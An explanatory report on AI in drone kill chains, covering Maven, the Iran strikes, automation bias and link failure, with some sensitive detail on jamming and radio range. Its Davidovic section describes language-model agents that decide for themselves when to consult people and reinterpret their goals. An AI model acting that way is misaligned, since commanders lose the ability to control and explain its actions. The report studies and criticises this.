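# Cloud and Edge AI in Autonomous Strike Drones, and Where Human Control Can Be Lost

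## What do "cloud", "edge" and "human control" mean in a strike system?

A strike drone is an uncrewed aircraft that attacks a target on land or at sea by dropping a weapon or by flying into it with an explosive charge. Drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Human pilots still steer most of these drones by video.

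Strike systems use artificial intelligence in two places. Large shared computers in data centres far from the front (the cloud) help staff sift intelligence, find targets and plan missions. Small computers at or near the place of action (the edge), some of them on the drone, help with navigation and recognition and may steer the last seconds of the attack. A kill chain is the military term for the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. In a hybrid kill chain, cloud computers contribute to some decisions and computers on the drone contribute to others, and it can be hard to tell which person decided on the attack, and when.

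### One strike, step by step

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars and the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional strike carried out with technology that militaries already use. The search for a target starts with algorithms that compare satellite images of a town and, in one month, flag twelve sites of unusual activity. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army draws a virtual fence around the building and logs every phone that crosses it. This is work for a data centre because it needs a whole district's images and phone records at once.

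Then the army must identify what it has found. Software intercepts and translates a message from a phone inside the fence, and the words "launching soon" set off an emergency procedure. The analyst on duty does not speak the dialect and has no translator. Telecoms records tie the phone to a 30-year-old man. A scoring system gives him seven out of ten based on his contacts, posts and movements, and seven is the army's threshold for classing a resident as a member of the opposing force. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, reviews only part of it and confirms the score. The software for this step may run in the same data centre or on servers at a command post.

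Selecting a target means choosing a particular person or object to attack. In the story, a surveillance drone films four people loading crates into trucks, recognition software classifies them as men of military age by their size and gait, and the analyst recommends a strike before the convoy leaves. This software can run on the drone, at its ground station or further back. Approval requires a person with authority. It doesn't strictly require a computer, but the commander will usually be reading information that software has put on a screen.

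Suppose the commander approves, and the unit sends a small attack drone of a kind common in Ukraine. CSIS counts three to six people for such a mission: a pilot for each drone, someone who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and the commander, who decides whether to strike. The crew loads a route from the ground station and launches the drone. On the approach, the pilot steers over the link (the radio, satellite, mobile-phone or cable connection to the drone), or the drone's computer holds the course. In the terminal phase, when the drone homes in on its target, either the pilot keeps steering until impact or an onboard model (an AI model that runs on the drone) follows the object in the camera picture. Afterwards, another drone films the site, and people or software at the ground station or in the data centre assess the damage.

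The American military divides the same sequence into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) illustrates them with a real case. At about two in the afternoon on 7 April 2003, a report placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2.48 a B-1 bomber changed course to attack, and by three o'clock there was a crater. Most of that hour went on the steps before the bomber turned. Acting quickly did not improve the identification, and American troops captured Saddam alive that December. The six-step list also puts launch, approach and impact together under "engage". That suits a bomber with its crew on board, but a drone's link may hold at launch and fail on the way, so human control can differ between these stages.

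### Four places to compute

Each step runs on a computer that has the electricity, data and connection it needs. Four tiers of computer are common. The power figures are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Tier | Power | Data | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Megawatts, from the grid | Archives from many sensors: satellite images, phone records, intercepted messages, old drone footage | Very fast inside the building; a long network to the front |
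| Command post | Kilowatts, often from a generator | The unit's maps, reports and live video, with copies of some central data | Cable, satellite or radio, to the rear and to the crews |
| Ground station | Tens to hundreds of watts: a laptop or tablet | The mission plan and live video from one or a few drones | The link to the drone, and a second connection to the command post |
| Drone | A few watts to some tens of watts, from the battery that also turns the propellers | The current picture from its own sensors, and whatever the crew loaded before launch | The link, while it works |

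A data centre can run a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, over months of records. It is poorly suited to reacting when a truck turns a corner in front of the drone, because the picture has to travel to the data centre and an instruction has to travel back. Engineers call this delay latency. Enemy jamming, which drowns the radio signal with a stronger one, can stop the picture or the instruction from arriving at all. The drone's own computer works from a camera picture that is a fraction of a second old, but extra computing drains the battery and shortens the flight, and the crew has to choose the model and the data before take-off.

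CSIS sees autonomy on two levels and thinks most people miss the upper one, the orchestrator. This software turns a commander's goal into tasks for several drones or other machines. It merges intelligence feeds, tracks each drone's owner and location, and assigns the tasks. It can run in a data centre, at a command post or on a ground station. The tiers have no clear boundaries, which complicates any promise to keep a model in the cloud and therefore out of weapons.

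*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) objects to treating all of these uses of AI as one technology. It separates decision support, where software processes intelligence or nominates targets for people to consider, from AI inside the weapon, including "last mile targeting" for drones that lose contact with their operators. The distinction follows the cloud and edge tiers fairly closely, and it matters when drawing lessons from a failure because a remedy for one kind may do nothing for the other. For example, a bad translation in a data centre can put the wrong name on a target list, while a bad match on the drone can send it into the wrong truck.

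### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most writers quote the definition in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version used "human operator". Dropping "human" changes little, because the glossary defines an operator as a person. In 2026, a UN expert group agreed on similar wording for lethal systems, adding that the attack results in loss of life.

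The American definitions don't require a weapon to use AI. The Congressional Research Service stresses that they rest on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, however sophisticated the machine is. They therefore cover some weapons that are decades old. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that they include anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines. An anti-radiation missile homes on the emissions of an enemy radar, and if it searches for them after launch, no person has picked the particular radar that it hits. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) says that the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could detect and attack radars on its own from the early 1990s, was arguably an autonomous weapon by this test. An interceptor battery in automatic mode picks out incoming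 missiles and fires at them. Once a soldier arms a landmine, the weight of a foot or a wheel both selects the victim and sets off the charge. Mines would fall under the Pentagon's directive if it did not exempt them.

Lundgren and Wood consider the definition too broad for most detailed work. Read literally, it would cover a combat dog, or a chatbot that picks out people online and sends them propaganda. They keep its core but restrict it to machines, and they add details to be specified as each debate requires, such as which functions are autonomous and whether the weapon is for use against people or equipment. A narrower definition can also cause problems. The British defence ministry once reserved "autonomous" for systems that could understand higher-level intent, and could then declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

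The directive also has a semi-autonomous category, for weapons intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. These weapons may still find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and guide themselves to impact. The operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, such as a particular formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, but a model of tank is too general. Fire-and-forget missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it switches on.

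The category can thus depend on a forecast of where targets will be minutes later. Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm flying toward a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then search the area for individual tanks as members of the original group.

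A revision of the directive is overdue. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, but Lundgren and Wood, writing two months after that deadline, still quote the 2023 wording. CSIS wants the new version to cover orchestrators as well as drones, arguing that software that assigns targets also selects them. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would also broaden the directive, extending it to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* (2026).

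### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses different terms. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person intervenes. With the human out of the loop, no person is involved after activation. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to "operator-supervised" weapons, which the directive treats as a kind of autonomous weapon. American policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted shortly before the 2023 revision that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy.

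The labels describe a person's relation to a task, but a strike contains many tasks. With a fire-and-forget missile, the crew is in the loop while it picks the target and fires, and out of the loop from then until impact. The analyst in Airwars' story is in the loop for identification, because the case can't go forward without the analyst's confirmation, but nobody is in the loop for the translation on which that confirmation partly relies. Lundgren and Wood add that it matters which step the machine takes over. They worry much less about software that tracks a target a person has already identified than about software that finds the target and hands it to a person to track, though both arrangements have a human in the loop somewhere.

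The label also depends on how operators use the drone. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", meaning the aircraft can carry out the whole mission under supervision. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the human back in the loop. Just Security treats the Altius as a potentially autonomous weapon that its users operate as a semi-autonomous one. If so, a change of orders could move the drone from one category to the other without any change to the aircraft. A company or ministry that promises a human in the loop says little unless it specifies which step the human controls.

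### Knowledge, time and the power to stop

Meaningful human control is a more demanding standard, which requires people to have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack to be answerable for it. Their knowledge of the target and its surroundings must be current. Airwars' analyst had a machine translation and a score, with no practical way to check either. If a commander approves an attack at noon, the street may have changed by the time the weapon strikes.

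A person needs enough time to weigh the evidence and reach a different answer. Three minutes is not enough to go through a man's posts, calls and movements, and Airwars warns that such limits encourage automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's output without examining it. A pilot watching the terminal phase may have only seconds. The person also needs the power to stop the attack. Before launch, they can simply refuse. After launch, they need the link to stop it, so once jamming has cut the link, a pilot who saw a bus pull up in the last clear frame can't call off the attack.

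These conditions do not match the American categories, which depend on who selected the target and not on whether a person can still stop the weapon. An operator-supervised interceptor is classed as autonomous even though its crew can halt it, while a fire-and-forget missile is classed as semi-autonomous even though, in many cases, nobody can call it back.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2016 American diplomats told the United Nations that this standard was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the circumstances. The directive is firmer in requiring that operators get clear feedback and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator. A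 drone without a link cannot get that input, so it must break off.

No version of the human control standard is generally accepted. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, report that the UN expert group has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They would replace control with command, because they argue that control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. In their model, which is based on how officers lead subordinates, the commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leaves the execution to others. The analogy is weak when the subordinate is a drone, because a drone cannot be held responsible for what it does. An officer who trusts a lieutenant relies on someone who can see when an order no longer fits the situation and who will answer for carrying it out.

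Although the terms are disputed, an investigator could in principle identify the last human decision in any strike, which is the latest moment at which a person approved the attack and could still have refused it. If a pilot is steering over a working link, that decision comes within seconds of impact. If the drone flies on alone, it comes earlier, when the link is lost, at launch, or when a commander approves the attack some time before launch. Lawyers and ethicists disagree about whether approval that early still amounts to control.

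## What is decided before a drone is launched?

By the time a commander approves a strike, software and staff have already decided which places to watch, which objects look suspicious, which of those to propose as targets, and which weapons could reach them. If they make a mistake, the drone is launched on the basis of that mistake. The best-documented software of this kind is the American military's Maven Smart System, and its largest test so far is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

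### From sensor data to a mission file

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming more than its analysts could watch. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones recorded around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. Satellites produce even more. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an executive at the satellite company Maxar, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Google worked on Maven early on but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, an American data company, took over as the main contractor. CSIS puts the number of Maven users at roughly 80,000.

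The software first combines reports from different sensors into one picture, a step called fusion. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into Maven in 2024. In the Iran war, the sources included radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Analysts used to collect this data from separate terminals, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Maven, says they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

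Fusion involves judgement. If a radar and a camera report slightly different speeds, the fusion system has to determine whether they detected one truck or two. The analyst then sees one or two dots on a map and may never learn that the number of trucks was uncertain.

Next, computer-vision models search the pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts are supposed to check these labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected object and the software lists the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, compares them by time, distance and fuel, and can rank them. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next. Those transfers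 were slow, but each gave somebody a chance to notice an error.

For a drone, the end product is a mission file, the data that the crew loads before take-off. It typically holds a route, a location and limits on time and area. If an onboard model will take part in the attack, the file may also hold a picture or a category of object to match. The file records conclusions and has no obvious place for an analyst's doubts about a translation or the age of the photograph from which coordinates were taken.

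### What the makers claim and what is on record

Most of what outsiders know about Maven comes from Palantir's documents, staged demonstrations and officials who favour the system. The best public measure of its effect is an assessment of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. In those exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who said that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding the language model Claude raised it to 5,000.

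These measures of output don't show how many of the targets were correct. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates to support this. The little independent evidence on harm is unfavourable. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, examined early use of the technology in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after its introduction, with no sign that the AI had reduced it. This does not prove the software caused the increase, because the first Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

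Even less is publicly known about Lattice, a command system made by Anduril. The company describes it as a platform "built to accelerate complex kill chains" that connects thousands of sensors and weapons. According to Anduril, Lattice translates between their data formats, filters out noise, recommends actions such as sending a drone for a closer look, and passes orders to crewed and uncrewed machines, including autonomous weapons. No public evidence shows that a language model runs Lattice.

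Maven includes language models that let users question the system in ordinary language, upload documents for analysis and build assistants for particular tasks. Anthropic's Claude has filled this role through Palantir's software, though the Pentagon is replacing it after a dispute over contract limits. Accounts of what Claude did in the Iran war differ. According to Hvylya, The Washington Post reported that Maven, "powered by" Claude, suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both accounts can be true if vision models and databases produce the candidates and the language model helps people search and sort them. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar,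 2026) reports that the government stated in a lawsuit that it had used another language model, xAI's Grok, to enable strikes on Iran.

### When a language model runs the process

An analyst who puts questions to an AI assistant still directs the inquiry, but a language-model agent can take over that role. The agent combines a general-purpose model with memory and tools, so it can plan a task, carry out a step, examine the result and plan again until the task is complete.

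The philosopher Jovana Davidovic uses an example to explain the appeal of using AI agents to fuse data. In the middle of an operation, a commander says that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks which one. Older software can look only for things its programmers anticipated, such as an object crossing a perimeter. An agent could search every camera feed, find traces of blue that match the hostage's clothing in three of them, and say which truck is probably carrying the hostage and why. It is unclear how far armies have gone in using agents this way, but the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for developing them for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

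In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that the four features that make agents useful here also move judgement from people to the machine.

- **Initiative.** Older systems refer a case to a person at thresholds that people set in advance. An agent can determine for itself when to ask. If its records show that tree shade once changed the apparent colour of a certain vehicle, it may accept a weaker match next time, or send another sensor, without consulting anyone.
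- **Interpretation.** An agent reads reports, pictures and intercepts together and works out what they mean. It also interprets its own instructions. Even if programmers write a rule about when to consult a person, the model determines whether the rule applies.
- **Goal-seeking.** An order to keep control of the air over a sector becomes a list of smaller goals, which the agent reorders when a new radar track appears. The commander's intention reaches the battlefield in the agent's version.
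- **Memory.** An agent may raise its threat rating for a quiet area because a similar radar pattern once came before an ambush. Two situations that look identical to an observer can then get different treatment, and a reviewer will struggle to tell better knowledge from a mistake.

She sets a modest standard for human control, which is that human judgement should at least be part of the explanation of why a strike hit one target and not another. Fusion and intelligence analysis usually supply most of that explanation. If an agent does this work on its own initiative and interpretation, human judgement is no longer part of the explanation, even though a person still signs off on the strike. She concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use such agents for fusion and battle management in lethal operations under present and foreseeable conditions.

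Davidovic thinks that human checks can reduce the risks of object-recognition software on an attack drone, so her conclusion is narrower than a case against military AI. She argues that in a hybrid kill chain, human checks may help least with the software far from the front, although public debate concentrates on the drone.

### Three objections to Davidovic

One objection is that people exercise their judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. Davidovic replies that judgement exercised too far from the outcome no longer explains it, though she admits that nobody has settled how far is too far. Distance alone can't be the problem, but her reply is convincing if it depends on whether people know the rule the weapon follows. The crew of an anti-radiation missile doesn't choose the particular radar it hits, yet their decision explains the hit because they know the fixed rule the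 missile follows. An agent that revises its own goals during the operation has no such rule. Testing can estimate how often the agent errs, but it doesn't show a commander why the agent has proposed a particular truck.

She has more difficulty with the objection that people can supervise the agent while it works. She answers that it makes too many choices, too quickly and too randomly, for anyone to follow, so the supervisor would need another AI system, and someone would have to interpret that system's output too. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can watch every step, but it does not rule out human control at a few fixed points. Her own recommendations include parts of the system that no language model interprets. For example, a simple rule that no target goes forward without a recent image would apply a human decision to every case, however the agent behaved in between.

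The remaining objection is that a person still makes the final choice. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left his alibi out of the file. The officer's selection of evidence explains the wrongful charge far better than the prosecutor's signature. The comparison shows that final approval is not enough on its own, but prosecutors routinely rely on other people's evidence and often get it right. They can question the officer and request the whole file, and a court can punish an officer who hides evidence.

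Human intelligence officers also show initiative, interpret reports, pursue goals and remember past cases. Commanders have always depended on them, so these four features can't be the whole problem. A more important difference is that a commander can question a human analyst, who is accountable for the work. An AI agent can give reasons on request, but they may not match the process that led to its recommendation. Davidovic's argument is therefore strongest when the person who approves the recommendation cannot go back to the original evidence, or has no time to. Experiments and wars can show whether people do go back to it.

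### A prize for commanding drones in plain language

The Pentagon is paying companies to put language models between commanders and their machines. On 13 January 2026 it opened a competition worth up to $100 million for an orchestrator that takes spoken or written orders and works with air, land and sea vehicles. The sponsors want one operator to direct a group of vehicles through what Lieutenant General Frank Donovan calls "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the human, as "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why.

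Companies had until 25 January to apply, and those selected had to be ready for testing within ten days of being notified. Harder stages were to follow over six months. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes sample commands from the guidance. One is to place craft one to five in a formation, which a machine can do by geometry. Another is to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". To follow that order, the software needs some test for what counts as a threat.

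This makes a promise by several participants and officials hard to keep. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites people who said that OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no part in targeting. The Decoder reports that defence officials also wanted to confine generative AI to translation. "Translation" reasonably describes what happens to the formation command. But in the command about Line Bravo, turning "threat" into something a machine can detect helps decide what the drones will react to. CSIS's argument that software which assigns targets also selects them applies here too.

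Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that SpaceX and xAI also entered the contest and that Anthropic submitted a proposal. Google's proposal succeeded, but the company withdrew after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). The Pentagon said on 19 November that the programme had advanced and that it would publish results when the competition ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Until then, outsiders cannot tell how often the software misunderstands an order.

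The competition's guidance requires the software to work with an unreliable connection, and eventually with no access to the cloud at all. The software must also show operators realistically which vehicles they can still reach, "preventing false assumptions of control". The danger is that a commander who gives an order by voice and hears it confirmed could easily believe that every drone will obey the next order too.

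Descriptions of human control in a related Pentagon experiment differ. In a video of the test, held on 8 January, one drone led three others, which hit three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator said the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. The video alone doesn't show which description is right, and the answer could determine whether the swarm counts as an autonomous weapon.

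### The pace in Iran

Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, an average of one every 86 seconds. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven. The White House says American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, including over 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

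We can't tell from the rate of strikes how long anyone examined each target, because staff can prepare a target list months before a war. The average over the 38 days was about 340 strikes a day, far below the 5,000 targets that the intelligence official said Maven could process. If a military used all of that capacity, and 20 people each worked a 12-hour day to review the targets, they would have just under three minutes for each one, about the time that Airwars gave its fictional analyst. This calculation only combines the advertised figures, and no source reports that a cell of 20 people handled 5,000 targets in a day.

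In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the systems largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Steckler likewise finds that faster targeting has not brought strategic success. If so, the United States gave up time for review without gaining the success that was supposed to justify it.

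### How people treat a machine's advice

Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an early experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These students caught 59 per cent of the events the aid failed to report, while students without an aid caught 97 per cent, although the instruments showed both groups the right answer.

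*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments, with more than 500 participants in total, on a decision closer to the one at issue here. Participants saw a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then classified one of them from memory and chose whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. After their first answer, a robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

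These were volunteers in a deliberately uncertain task, and a trained officer with real intelligence might resist better. Experience with AI does seem to matter. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. A short course on a new targeting system might therefore make its users more likely to trust it too much.

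The best-known wartime account of such deference concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorizing a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people marked in error. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts differ on what Lavender was and, more importantly, on whether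 analysts carried out that examination. Outsiders have not been able to inspect the system or its records.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Staff choose a cruise missile's target by the same process they use for a drone's.

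The school was once part of the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) says a wall was built between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, and that old American target lists may still have shown the school as a military building. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that a preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible. Investigators did not yet fully understand how outdated data had reached Central Command.

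AI's role in the error has not been established. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes. In March, officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by late November.

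These accounts are compatible, since human error and a software recommendation could both have contributed. Software could have ranked the site correctly based on an old record, and a person could have approved it without checking the record's age.

Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Pentagon's own target-development platform contained such alerts. If the sources are right, staff disregarded the software's warnings, so this was not simple automation bias. The check they skipped would not have required advanced technology, since the wall around the school is visible in the satellite images that NPR examined.

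## Why does the link to the drone fail?

A pilot who sees the target through the drone's camera can catch some of the mistakes staff made before launch, such as a school that an outdated list shows as a military building. That check depends on the link, which CSIS describes as the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. Delay, terrain, jamming and crowded frequencies can each break the link or make it useless, but they affect some kinds of control more than others. A pilot needs continuous video with little delay to steer a drone into a moving truck, but can order it to break off with one short message.

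### Delay

Latency in the link adds to the pilot's own reaction time. The picture shows where the drone was a moment ago, and the command arrives after it has moved again, so a pilot on a slow link keeps correcting errors that have already changed. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 7.5 metres in a quarter of a second, about the time a person needs to react to something they see, and 45 metres in 1.5 seconds. Pilots of first-person-view (FPV) drones, who steer through video goggles, need extremely low latency, according to *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank.

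The slowest links run through geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator at a height of almost 36,000 kilometres. A signal travelling at the speed of light takes about 0.24 seconds to reach the satellite and come back down. The picture makes this trip to reach the pilot, and the pilot's command makes it again to reach the drone, so the total delay is at least 0.48 seconds, during which the drone flies 14 metres. Commercial services take longer because the rest of the network adds delay. HughesNet, an American geostationary service, had a median latency of 683 milliseconds in early 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *GEO satellite internet from HughesNet and Viasat can’t compete with LEO Starlink* (2025).

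Low-orbit satellites are 30 to 65 times closer. Starlink, the largest such network, gives its median latency in the United States as 25.7 milliseconds at busy hours. *A First Look at Starlink In-Flight Performance* (2025) reports median round trips of 23 milliseconds on one flight and 62 on another. Travel up to the satellite and down to the ground station accounted for less than 7 milliseconds, and the researchers suspect that queues and routing added much of the rest. Latency also depends on where the signal comes down. *Starlink in Northern Europe* (2025) reports that a round trip from Oulu in Finland took 55 milliseconds to Frankfurt but 85 to Helsinki, because the traffic for Helsinki went through Germany first.

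*Starlink in Northern Europe* also gives round-trip times from Oulu over ground networks of about 33 milliseconds to Frankfurt and 15 to Helsinki. For *Towards Reliable Connectivity*, Ramírez-Arroyo, Peñaherrera-Pulla and Mogensen (2025) drove around Copenhagen with two mobile and two satellite connections running at once. They expected longer delays on the satellite network OneWeb than on Starlink, because OneWeb's ground stations are further from Denmark. A direct radio signal travels 10 kilometres in about a thirtieth of a millisecond.

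The network may account for only a small part of the delay. *The OODA Loop of Cloudlet-based Autonomous Drones* (Bala, Chanana and colleagues, 2024) reports timings for a small civilian drone that sent video over a 4G network to a nearby server and received commands back. The full loop took at least 527 milliseconds, in which a drone flying at 30 metres a second would travel 16 metres. The two trips over 4G took only 69 milliseconds. The drone took 253 milliseconds to capture, compress and pass on the picture, and 173 milliseconds to start moving its camera after a command arrived. The total excludes the time a model would need to analyse the picture, so a faster network alone would not let a distant computer fly the drone well.

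Half a second of delay makes a moving truck very hard to hit, but it has much less effect on a pilot's ability to stop an attack. A pilot who reacts in a quarter of a second must see the reason to stop at least 7.5 metres before impact on a direct radio link, or about 22 metres before impact on an ideal geostationary link. In both cases, the drone needs more time to turn away. The delay therefore moves the last human decision less than a second earlier, if the link still works at that point.

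### The horizon and the last few metres

Most drone radios use frequencies that travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits their range. The usual estimate is

d = 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is the range in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the way air bends radio waves slightly downwards, which carries them a little past the visible horizon. If the pilot's antenna is 10 metres high and the drone flies at 100 metres, the range is 4.12 × (3.16 + 10), or about 54 kilometres. When the drone descends to 2 metres, the range falls to 4.12 × (3.16 + 1.41), or about 19 kilometres.

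The 19-kilometre limit assumes smooth ground. Trees, buildings and hills cut the signal much sooner. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) recounts that pilots were often up to 10 kilometres from the drone, well inside that limit, and still lost contact as it neared the ground. Suppose a row of 15-metre trees stands half a kilometre in front of a target 10 kilometres away. The trees hide the drone from a 10-metre antenna once it drops below about 15 metres. If it is descending at 15 metres a second, the pilot loses contact for the last second of the attack.

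A drone has to fly close to the ground to hit a ground target, so it often loses its signal just as its camera picture becomes most informative. A pilot may see a vehicle from 100 metres up, but the markings on its door or a child beside it may come into the camera's view only after trees have blocked the signal. Jajcay describes pilots who climbed, pointed the drone at the target and relied on inertia to carry it there after they lost control. This worked badly against small targets such as doorways. Even though these drones had no AI, the pilots made their last decision before the final dive.

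### Jamming

Whether a jammer drowns out the pilot depends on how strongly each signal reaches the drone. A radio signal spreads out as it travels, so its strength falls with the square of the distance (the inverse-square law). If a pilot 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer 1 kilometre from it transmit with equal power, the drone receives the jammer's signal (10 ÷ 1)² = 100 times as strongly as the pilot's. The pilot would need 100 times the power to match the jammer, and such a strong signal would help the enemy find the pilot.

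Just after launch, the drone is close to its pilot and far from the jammer, but the balance shifts in the jammer's favour as the drone approaches its target. The calculation assumes clear paths and similar antennas. Radios that hop between frequencies or focus their signal in one direction can resist jamming better than it suggests. Jajcay wrote in mid-2025 that frequency hopping was starting to appear on FPV drones but was still rare.

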